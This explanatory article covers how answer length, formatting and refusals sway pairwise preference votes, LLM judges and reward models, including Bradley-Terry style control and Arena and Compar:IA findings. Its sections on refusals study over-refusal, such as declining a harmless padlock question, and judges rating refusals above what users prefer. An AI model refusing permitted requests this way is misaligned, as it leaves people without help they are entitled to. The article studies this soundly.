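# How length, style and refusals affect which language-model answer is preferred

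## What is a pairwise preference judgement, and when is a preference a bias?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Most of what people ask for, such as an explanation, a cover letter or advice about a landlord, has no single correct answer, so researchers can't mark each reply right or wrong. Instead, they show a person or another model two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, sometimes allowing a tie. This choice is called a pairwise preference judgement. Researchers and developers collect thousands of these judgements to rank models and to train them.

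Both uses rest on the assumption that the better answer tends to be chosen. But the choice can also depend on an answer's length, its use of bullet points, or whether it is a refusal. Researchers call many of these effects "bias", but they don't always mean the same thing by the word.

### Four kinds of rater

Arena is the best-known site where members of the public choose between model answers. It began as a research project at UC Berkeley and was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it and shows their answers without names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists four options for the votes of 2023 and 2024: one answer is better, the other is better, tie, or both are bad. A voter who chooses "both are bad" is judging the answers against a private minimum rather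 than against each other. The site shows the models' names after the vote, and according to LMArena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. As of November 2026, Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* still describes this kind of blind vote.

Arena voters get no list of criteria. LMArena told its visitors, "You decide." Voters have a stake in the answer because they wrote the prompt, and they know what they wanted from it. But they may well not know whether an answer is true, which could be why they asked.

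Arena turns the votes into rankings with a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that converts wins and losses into one strength score per language model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model's score is published. Arena also gives companies conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models.

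Paid annotators judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for every 20 questions. The questions came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 that the researchers wrote, each with a follow-up. The annotators received written instructions on what to weigh, a request to use the tie button sparingly, and, for some questions, a reference solution. Training labels often have the same form. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection that *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) draws on, each item holds an instruction, two candidate answers and a human's choice. Annotators may be more careful than a passing visitor, but they have no use of their own for the answer.

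An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. Zheng and colleagues prompt their judge to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to explain its comparison briefly, and then to print a code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. They also instruct it, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", which is slightly at odds with considering depth and level of detail, since detail takes words. LLM judges are fast and cheap, and as Pasch (2025) points out in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, developers now use them in training and model selection as well as in benchmarks.

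A reward model works differently, because it never compares anything. Developers train it on preference labels until it gives winning answers higher scores than losing ones. After that it takes a prompt and a single answer and returns one number. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write out how two such numbers become a preference. If the answers score s1 and s2, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

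1 / (1 + e^(s2 − s1)).

Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give the first answer about an 82% chance of being preferred. So do scores of 12.0 and 10.5, because only the gap matters. Researchers can therefore test a reward model much as they test an LLM judge, by checking which of two answers comes out ahead, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes. The scores are mainly used to train another model. That model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the trained model learns to produce whatever raises the score.

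A tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are useless, or, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, that the prompt was so easy any model would have managed it. Analysts may drop ties, give half a vote to each side or count them against one side. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) presents these three options side by side. A reader therefore has to check how ties were treated before comparing two win rates.

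Position can also complicate the judgement, since a rater who reads both answers may favour whichever came first (or second), regardless of content. Zheng and colleagues ran their LLM judge twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. A reward model doesn't have this problem because it scores each answer alone.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose somebody types: "I've lost the key to my garden shed. How do I get a cheap padlock off?" Four models reply.

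- Full answer: "Bolt cutters will go through the shackle of a cheap padlock in seconds. If you can't get the jaws around it, use a hacksaw, or unscrew the hasp from the door."
- Answer with a disclaimer: "I don't condone breaking into property that isn't yours. That said, bolt cutters will go through the shackle of a cheap padlock in seconds," and so on, as in the full answer.
- Ethical refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with defeating locks, as this could assist a burglary. A locksmith may be able to help you."
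- Technical refusal: "I can't see your padlock and don't know the model, so I'm unable to tell you how to remove it."

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, sorts answers by whether they attempt the task and whether the reason for holding back is moral or practical. The full answer is "normal". An ethical refusal declines on grounds of safety, law or morality, and a technical refusal declines because the model lacks the ability, data or information. A disclaimer states a concern or limitation but still attempts the task. The disclaimer above is ethical. An example of the remaining category, a technical disclaimer, might be "I can't tell which padlock you have, but bolt cutters will cut most cheap ones."

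Pasch counts a refusal that suggests an alternative, such as calling a locksmith, as a refusal all the same. If an answer cites both the risk of burglary and the inability to see the padlock, Pasch classifies it as an ethical refusal.

Some answers still fall between the categories. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal, given in reply to a question about hacking a computer, is an apology and "I cannot help with that request". It gives no reason, so the labeller has to infer one from the prompt, which is easier for hacking than for a padlock. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, avoid this guess by putting refusals without a reason in their own class, separate from those that cite inability, the model's own rules or the wrongness of the request. They also classify an answer by what it does, so one that opens with "I can't help with that" and then recommends bolt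 cutters counts as compliance.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) defines refusal more narrowly, counting only cases where the model declines for reasons of content or ethics. This definition excludes the technical refusal above, so refusal rates from two studies may measure different things.

The ethical refusal in the example is also an over-refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. The owner wants to get into their own shed, but their question shares most of its words with one a burglar would ask.

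Now change the prompt to: "My neighbour is away until Sunday. How do I get the padlock off their shed without anyone noticing?" The same refusal, word for word, is still an ethical refusal, but it is no longer an over-refusal. So over-refusal depends on the request and the answer together, and nobody can count over-refusals by reading answers alone. (A burglar can type "my shed" too, of course, and the model has no way to check. Calling a request harmless is a judgement about who is likely to be asking, and about how much the answer would help the wrong person.)

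### Three standards for calling a preference a bias

The owner of the shed will presumably vote for the full answer over either refusal, because the refusals left the shed locked. The drop in the chance of winning that comes with refusing is called the refusal penalty, but its existence alone does not make it a bias. A preference is a bias only relative to a standard it departs from, and the literature uses at least three different standards.

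Under the equal-substance standard, a preference is a bias if it persists when two answers have the same content and differ only in presentation. For example, a padded copy of the full answer might explain what a padlock is and recommend the bolt cutters twice. A rater who reliably picks that copy over the original is responding to length.

Researchers build such pairs deliberately. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list, had a model rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any traces of rewriting should appear in both. They call the share of pairs in which the exaggerated version wins the "skew".

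Keeping the content equal is hard. In an example of padding from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that mentions jogging, cycling and thirty minutes a day, none of which appear in the short version. A reader might therefore have a good reason to prefer the long version.

Refusals make the problem worse. In the shed example, neither refusal helps the owner open the door, but one hints that the owner might be a burglar. A steady preference for one refusal over the other may therefore be a response to more than wording.

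Under the human-reader standard, which does not depend on presentation, an LLM judge or reward model is biased if its picks differ systematically from the picks people make. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure this as "miscalibration", the share of pairs on which the model disagrees with the majority of three human raters. Pasch's term "moderation bias" also fits this standard, since it means that LLM judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than human users do. Pasch explicitly declines to say which side is right.

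The early case for LLM judges also rested on their agreement with people. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges, especially GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on 85% of pairs and two human annotators agreed on 81%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With ties included, and with verdicts that flipped when the order of the answers changed counted as ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

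GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. A judge can do this just by siding with the majority. For example, if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

High average agreement with people can also hide a judge's consistent quirk. Suppose one pair in twenty-five includes an ethical refusal, and a judge always picks the refusal while people always pick the other answer. If the judge matches people on every other pair, it still agrees with them 96% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that scoring judges by their agreement with people can obscure what is peculiar to each judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cautions that the 2023 result does not establish reliability for every domain, rubric or level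 of risk. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety, so it is weak evidence about refusals.

Under the normative standard, a preference is a bias if it departs from what the answer ought to be. Arithmetic determines the right answer to a sum, but for a refusal someone has to state and defend a norm, such as "help with harmless requests and decline to assist a burglary". Definitions can also mix standards. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* defines length bias as favouring longer answers of "comparable or lower" quality, where "comparable" refers to equal substance and judging quality to be "lower" requires a view of what makes an answer good.

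A single vote can count as biased under one of these standards but not another. Suppose an LLM judge picks the padded copy of the full answer, and most people pick it too. The judge is biased under the equal-substance standard but not under the human-reader standard. Whether it is biased under the normative standard depends on whether one thinks an answer should be brief.

Suppose the judge prefers the ethical refusal to the full answer. The equal-substance standard doesn't apply, because only the full answer helps the person open the door. On the original prompt, the judge's preference is a bias by both of the other standards, because it goes against the owner's preference and against any norm that favours helping with harmless requests. On the prompt about the neighbour's shed, the person asking still wants the padlock off and votes for the full answer. If most such voters do the same,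 the judge's preference for the refusal is a bias by the human-reader standard but correct by the normative one, and the reverse is true of the voters' preference.

Whether a judge is biased by the human-reader standard also depends on which humans supply the comparison. Paid annotators whose instructions mention safety might well choose the refusal for the neighbour prompt. By that comparison the judge would no longer be biased, even though it had not changed.

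## How does a regression separate length, style and refusal from answer quality?

To call a preference a bias by any of these standards, we need to know how strong it is, and raw win rates are a poor guide. If the longer answer wins 60% of an arena's votes, voters may like length, or the strongest models may happen to write long answers. A regression is meant to separate these explanations by estimating each model's strength and the additional effect of length at the same time.

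### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every language model a positive number, its strength. The chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three votes in four.

As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain, it is convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, written here as β. The strengths are then e^(β_A) and e^(β_B), and dividing top and bottom by e^(β_A) gives

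P(A wins) = e^(β_A) / (e^(β_A) + e^(β_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A)) = σ(β_A − β_B).

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The same formula turns two reward-model scores into a preference. The gap β_A − β_B is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10.

The analyst estimates each model's strength, β, from the votes. Each vote becomes a row in a table with one column per model. The row has +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model, and the outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. Logistic regression then finds the values of β that make the votes most probable. Adding the same constant to every β does not change the predictions, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, for example by making the βs sum to zero.

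Arenas usually publish the result on a friendlier scale. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of 137,293 French-language votes from the French government's arena Compar:IA, use

rating = 1000 + 400 × β / ln 10.

A 400-point rating gap gives the higher-rated model ten-to-one odds of being preferred, and a 100-point gap gives it a 64% chance.

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that were never made. If A has odds of 3 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 2 to 1 against C, the model assumes that A has odds of 6 to 1 against C. This assumption lets an arena rank a hundred language models without comparing every pair. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard example of where it fails, because no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle.

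### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that had built the Arena, added style to this regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* keeps the model terms and adds one set of style terms:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z).

The list z contains four differences between the two answers: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference has its own coefficient in γ, and γ·z is the sum of the differences multiplied by their coefficients. The regression estimates β and γ together. The new β describes how a model would do against a rival whose answer had the same length and formatting.

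LMSYS does not use the plain difference in length. It computes

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and does the same for the other three features. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and a reader notices. Hardly anyone notices the difference between 520 tokens and 500, though the gap is again 20 tokens. The formula gives 0.33 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. It also keeps every value between −1 and 1, so one enormous answer can't dominate the fit. (Two answers without any headers give 0/0, and the analyst has to assign a value, most naturally zero.) LMSYS then standardises each feature, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation across all the contests. That puts the four coefficients on a common scale.

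LMSYS fitted the regression three ways, with these coefficients:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally strong, so that β_A − β_B is zero, and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, the coefficient of 0.249 gives A a σ(0.249), or about 56%, chance of being preferred. That is equivalent to a lead of 400 × 0.249 / ln 10, or 43 points, on the rating scale. An increase of one standard deviation in headers is equivalent to about 4 points. The gain in probability depends on A's starting chance. If A already had an 80% chance, the same extra length would raise its odds from 4 to about 5.1, but its chance only to about 84%.

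Small advantages of this kind can reorder models whose scores are close. When the regression included all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for length alone or formatting alone moved Grok-2-mini down to 15th.

These figures describe the voters and models of 2024, but the method is still in use. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of the Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

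### Percentage points instead of odds

Some studies use ordinary least squares, which fits a straight line, in place of the logistic curve. The outcome is 1 if an answer won and 0 otherwise, and the equation for Pasch's Arena votes looks roughly like this:

win = a + b₁ × (ethical refusal) + b₂ × (technical refusal) + b₃ × (ethical disclaimer) + b₄ × (technical disclaimer) + c × length + d × similarity to the prompt + the same terms for the opposing answer + error.

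The first four variables are indicators, equal to 1 if the answer belongs to that category and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary answer has 0 for all four, so each indicator's b compares its category with ordinary answers. Because the outcome is 0 or 1, its average is a win rate, and multiplying a coefficient by 100 gives the difference in percentage points. Pasch's coefficient of −0.322 for ethical refusals means a win rate about 32 points lower, and the coefficient of 0.108 for length means a win rate about 11 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length.

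A linear model's effects are in percentage points, which are easier to explain than changes in log-odds, but its predictions can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Ordinary answers in Pasch's data won about 36% of the time. Subtracting 32 points for refusing on ethical grounds and another 11 for being one standard deviation shorter than average gives a predicted win rate of about −7%. The logistic curve flattens as it nears 0 or 1, so its predictions stay within that range.

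When two answers are about equally likely to win, the two methods roughly agree. The logistic curve has a slope of one quarter at its midpoint, so dividing a logistic coefficient by four gives the approximate effect in percentage points. LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 becomes about 6 points. Comparing that 6 with Pasch's 11 doesn't show which group of voters cared more about length, because a "standard deviation" is a different amount of text in each analysis. LMSYS measured the relative difference in length between two answers, whereas Pasch measured the length of one answer and entered the opponent's separately.

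### Choices that change the estimates

Both methods require decisions that can greatly change a coefficient. The first is how to count ties, since neither a win-or-loss outcome nor the basic Bradley-Terry formula allows for them. The Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, and Huang and colleagues, who follow its procedure, treat "both are bad" the same way. Pasch counts a tie as neither a win nor a loss and runs separate regressions for wins and losses, so the two effects can differ in size. Ethical refusals were associated with 32 percentage points fewer wins but only 27 points more losses. The other 5 points are extra ties, because wins, losses and ties add up to 100%.

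The method of counting ties greatly affects the win rate of refusals, because so many of them end in ties. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 8% of votes, lost 51% and tied 41%. Counting only outright wins gives a win rate of 8%, dropping ties gives 14%, and counting each tie as half a win, as the Arena does, gives 28.5%.

Another option is to model ties as a separate outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes two classic ways to do this. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge can't tell two competitors apart when their scores differ by less than some threshold, and so declares a tie. In the Davidson model, a tie has a weight equal to a tie parameter times the square root of the product of the two strengths. With strengths of 4 and 1 and a tie parameter of 1, the weights for a win, loss and tie are 4, 1 and 2, so the stronger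 model wins 57% of the time, loses 14% and ties 29%.

In both versions, ties become more likely as the models get closer in strength. But two refusals can tie even when the models differ greatly in strength, because both answers are useless. Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie parameter for all pairs left errors of more than 10% in fitting the Arena's ties. Giving each model its own tendency to tie cut the errors about a hundredfold.

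The Bradley-Terry regression includes a term for each model (a dummy variable), whereas Pasch's table lists none. Without such terms, a regression can attribute a model's general weakness to its refusals. Suppose a weak model wins 30% of the time when it answers and 10% when it refuses, while a strong model wins 50% and 30%. Refusing lowers each model's win rate by 20 percentage points. If the weak model writes nine of every ten refusals and the two models write equal numbers of ordinary answers, refusals win 12% of the time overall and ordinary answers 40%, a gap of 28 points. The extra 8 points arise because the weaker model wrote most of the refusals.

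Estimates from real data change in the same way. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out the model terms, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% when they included the terms. For average sentence length, the figure fell from 23.7% to 2.3% once the terms were included, so nearly all of that pattern came from differences between models.

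An answer's chance of being preferred also depends on its opponent. A prompt that makes one model refuse will often make the other refuse too, so refusals face other refusals more often than ordinary answers do. A regression that ignored the opponent would underestimate how much refusing lowers an answer's chance. Bradley-Terry accounts for the opponent by using the differences between the two answers' features. Least squares needs the opponent's features as separate terms, so Pasch includes them.

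Repeated voters affect the uncertainty around an estimate more than the estimate itself. The usual formulas treat fifty votes from one person who loves bullet points as if they came from fifty different people, so they understate the uncertainty. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measures whether people send another message after a refusal, which is a different outcome from a vote, but the same statistics apply. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it used 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users. Allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, leaving about as much precision as 700 independent conversations would give. An estimate that would have been statistically significant no longer was. Zilinskas and colleagues could not make this check because the Compar:IA data contain no user identifiers. They resampled votes by calendar week instead, which allows for changes over time but not for many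 votes from the same person.

Finally, features that tend to occur together are hard to separate. Long answers tend to have more lists, so the regression can separate the effect of lists from that of length only by using contests that break this pattern, such as a long answer in plain paragraphs against a short bulleted one. In LMSYS's table, the coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included. The lower figure describes lists among answers of similar length, while the higher one includes some of the effect of length. Zilinskas and colleagues found the same overlap among formatting features. Their estimates for headers and lists each fell by about 60% when they fitted all five formatting features together. A small sample makes separating features harder. With 795 votes, Huang and colleagues could not rule out a length effect of zero.

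### Putting refusals into the regression

LMSYS suggested in 2024 that common words associated with refusal could serve as another style feature. The extended formula would be

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z + δ × (r_A − r_B)),

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. If only A refuses, the last term is δ, and if both refuse it vanishes. Suppose δ were −1 (an invented value). A refusal against an equally strong model that answers would then win 27% of the time, the equivalent of losing 174 rating points for that one vote. A researcher who wants to keep ethical and technical refusals apart can give each its own indicator and coefficient.

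To detect refusals, Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers, and it assigned the right category 88% of the time. Searching for a list of refusal words would be cruder, because an answer such as "I can't tell which padlock you have, but bolt cutters will cut most cheap ones" contains "I can't" and still answers the question. As Kireyev notes, classification errors unrelated to the vote generally pull the estimated effect of refusal towards zero, because some answers are counted as refusals and some refusals as answers.

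It is less clear whether length belongs in the same regression, because refusing usually makes an answer short. With length included, δ compares a refusal with an equally short answer that attempts the task, which suits someone asking whether voters resent the refusal itself. Without length, δ also includes the effect of the answer being shorter, which suits a developer who wants to know how much refusing lowers the chance of being preferred. The Arena's 2024 regression included length but had no refusal term. Since refusals are short and tend to lose, its length coefficient probably included some of the penalty for refusing.

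Including refusals in the regression also changes what the ranking means, because the score β would describe each model as if it refused exactly as often as its rivals. A model that refuses to answer half its users would get a flattering score, which is useful for studying the quality of its answers but misleading for anyone choosing an assistant.

### Why the coefficients are associations

A regression can give length a positive coefficient even if adding words to an answer would not win it votes, because length may go along with something else that voters value. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where one answer works through the steps, which makes it both longer and better. Working through the steps is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the measured feature, length, and the vote.

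For a straight-line regression with one omitted factor, the size of the distortion follows from a simple formula:

estimated effect of length = true effect of length + (effect of quality) × (extra quality that comes with extra length).

Suppose voters don't care about length, but one unit of quality raises the win rate by 10 points, and answers that are one standard deviation longer are on average half a unit better. The regression's estimated effect of length will be 5 points per standard deviation. Collecting more votes will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it.

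Style control then subtracts those 5 points from models that write long answers, even though the points came from better answers. A style-controlled score may therefore measure quality more accurately than a raw score, or it may leave out part of what made the model good, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and did not account for a link between length and quality.

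Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusted rankings agree better than raw ones with capability tests that involve no voting, and found that they do not. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting, and 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. The uncertainty is wide enough to include no change, so this is weak evidence that the adjustment removes some of the effect of answer quality, but it is a reason not to assume that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

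In a pairwise vote, both answers respond to the same prompt from the same person, so an easy topic or a cheerful voter can't by itself favour one answer over the other. This protection is weaker for refusals, because the prompt largely determines which models refuse, and people who choose to write risky prompts may penalise a refusal more or less than other people would. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) therefore uses the Arena's data to model both whether a person writes a risky prompt and which answer they prefer.

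### Designs closer to experiments

The cleanest test of formatting would show voters the same answer, randomly assigning some to see it with bullet points and others in plain paragraphs. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues still recommended that arenas run such an experiment.

Edited pairs, like the repeated lists of Zheng and colleagues, come close to isolating the effect of length. The researcher decides which answer to lengthen, so quality can't have caused the extra length. The edit is the weak point, because a language model told to change one thing will usually change others.

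Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many of these side effects when testing reward models. What they want to know is the average of

R(answer with the feature) − R(the same answer without it),

where R is the reward model's score. They ask GPT-4o to write the missing version, and one of their examples shows what goes wrong. The feature is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to anybody. The original review starts with "It", is full of typing errors, and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with "Great", correcting the spelling along the way, and the score rises to −5.6. Taken at face value, starting with a vowel costs two points.

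They correct for this by rewriting the review a second time. GPT-4o turns the clean review back into one that starts with "It", and this version also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typing errors, gives an effect of zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues build their pairs on the same principle.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average if the side effects are the same in both directions of rewriting and add to the score independently of the feature under study. Spelling corrections probably meet both conditions. The conditions are harder to meet when studying length, because a rewriter has to drop content to shorten an answer and invent content to lengthen it.

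The double rewrite did well in tests where the true effect should have been close to zero. As the researchers misspelled a larger share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the estimates from plain averages and single rewrites moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near it. The researchers also used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, since length should hardly affect whether a review sounds positive. The double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero, while the plain averages varied with the make-up of the data. For leading reward models of 2024, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than plain averages did, so some of the apparent preference for length came from other differences between the long and short answers.

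This method doesn't work well for refusals. To turn a refusal into an answer, the rewriter must supply everything the refusal left out, so the measured effect depends on how good the new answer is.

Matched pairs require no rewriting. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer it. Kireyev searches conversation logs for such cases. In one pair, two people sent Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent, gangster-style speech. The person it refused left, and the person it answered continued the conversation. A second estimator uses all the risky prompts and adjusts for their content and their riskiness, as measured by a moderation score.

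The adjustment can remove most of a refusal's apparent effect. For the model Koala-13b, people were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared similar conversations, and the interval around the smaller estimate includes zero. The unadjusted gap is larger because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies. The adjustment made far less difference for early versions of GPT-4, so unadjusted figures can't all be reduced by the same proportion. Kireyev points out that Pasch's analysis of Arena votes makes no causal adjustment of this kind. However, Pasch's voters compared two answers to the same prompt, so the Arena penalty would not necessarily shrink as Koala's did.

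Matching only controls for differences that the researcher can measure, so Kireyev calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each result. In 6 of the 13 main cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal within a matched pair. In the others, a weaker one would be enough. The method also gives imprecise estimates when a model's refusals are too predictable, as with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts.

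### Modelling the gap between judges and people

All of these methods estimate what one kind of rater rewards. By the human-reader standard, however, a bias is a difference between two kinds of rater. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model that difference directly:

judge's score = b × human score + g·x.

Each score measures how strongly a rater leans towards the second answer over the first, and x lists differences between the answers, such as length or bold text. Two cut-off points divide the scores into wins for the first answer, ties and wins for the second. If g is zero for a feature, the judge treats that feature as people do. g is positive if the judge rewards the feature more than people do, and negative if it rewards it less.

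The human score cannot be observed because each pair has only one vote, so the researchers start with the judge's score. They obtain the judge's probability for each verdict, either from its output probabilities or by asking it 50 times, and convert those probabilities into a score. They then solve the equation for the human score, which gives (judge's score − g·x) / b, and fit this expression to the human votes with a version of logistic regression for ordered outcomes.

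They applied this to six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, and up to 5,000 Arena prompts. All six gave length less credit than the voters did, with coefficients from −0.54 to −2.05. They also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text. The sizes are hard to compare across judges because each judge has its own scale, and a judge that is nearly certain of every verdict has larger coefficients. A judge can favour long answers and still favour them less than people do, so the result for length is compatible with the common complaint that LLM judges love long answers, which is the reason for length-controlled versions of benchmarks such as AlpacaEval. Removing such a judge's preference for length would move it further from human voters.

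On technical prompts the researchers found no significant differences, though splitting the data left them with a smaller sample. Maia Polo and colleagues describe all their estimates as associations. Comparing two raters on the same answers removes the effect of any quality that both notice, but not of quality that only one notices. If long answers contain more mistakes, and a judge catches mistakes that voters miss, the judge's coefficient for length will be negative even if length itself doesn't affect its judgments.

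## How much do length and formatting sway human voters?

Human voters tend to prefer the longer and more heavily formatted of two answers. For ordinary differences between answers the preference is modest, raising the favored answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to somewhere between 50% and 60%, depending on the feature and how researchers measure it. When one answer is several times as long as the other, the preference is large. Findings from 2025 and 2026 studies are consistent on these points but differ on which feature matters most, and the studies cannot show how much of the preference is a mistake on the voters' part.

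### The French votes

The fullest account comes from Compar:IA, which the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 votes from its July 2026 release, excluding ties, and ranked the 116 models that had at least 100 contests each. Visitors can exchange several messages with two models before voting and can continue afterwards, as they did in 11% of the conversations. The researchers rebuilt the text as it stood at the moment of the vote so that models would not get credit for bullet points they wrote later.

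They fitted the Bradley-Terry regression with one formatting feature at a time, then with all five together, and then with thirteen features that also covered length, readability, sentence length and vocabulary. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it is one standard deviation ahead on a feature.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too | Chance of winning an even contest, from the previous column |
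|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% | 50.4% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% | 53.9% |

Percentage changes in odds sound bigger than the changes they make to the chance of winning. An even contest has odds of 1, so 19.0% higher odds are 1.19, which gives a 54.3% chance of winning (1.19 / 2.19), or about four extra wins in a hundred. Gains from several features add up. In the joint regression, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length and all five formatting features would have odds of about 1.38, or a 58% chance of winning.

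Every formatting estimate shrinks when the regression includes the other four variables, because answers with many headers also tend to have more bold text and more lists. Even if voters cared only about bold text, headers would have a positive coefficient in a regression that left bold text out, and that coefficient would drop to zero once bold text was included.

Length looks weak in this table partly because the regression's thirteen features also include the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text grows, because words like "the" recur. Its coefficient is strongly negative (26.3% lower odds per standard deviation), so it absorbs some of the advantage of long answers. The 8.3% for length applies to an answer that is longer but repeats its words no more than the shorter one, and few longer answers do this.

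The vocabulary measure in the table avoids this problem by computing the ratio within a sliding window of 50 tokens, which makes it nearly independent of length. It has the largest positive coefficient, but this may not be a matter of style. An answer about a padlock that mentions the shackle, the hasp and a hacksaw has a more varied vocabulary than one that repeats "the lock", and it is also more useful. The association remained when the researchers left out capitalised words, a rough way of removing names, but they did not conclude that voters have a taste for rich vocabulary.

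When many models have similar scores, a small bias among voters can change a model's rank by many places. When the regression controlled for formatting alone, Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When it controlled for all thirteen features, 36 of the 116 models moved ten places or more. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places. Raw and fully adjusted ratings were still strongly correlated, at 0.93.

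Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which adjusts for length and formatting by default, moved some models even further. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 1st with the adjustment and 47th without it, while Mistral Medium 2508 ranked 28th with it and 2nd without it. Many readers will find the adjusted order more believable, but this isn't an independent check because, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, their belief comes from what they already think of these models. Even after the adjustment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked well above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

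### Where the tilt is stronger

Bold text swayed voters much less when they had sent more than one message. In the formatting-only regression, one standard deviation of extra bold raised the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56.5% when people voted after one message, but only to 51.8% when they voted after two or more. In the joint regression, the odds of winning were 15.8% higher after one message and 3.1% higher after two or more. The coefficients for length and vocabulary variety differed little between the two groups.

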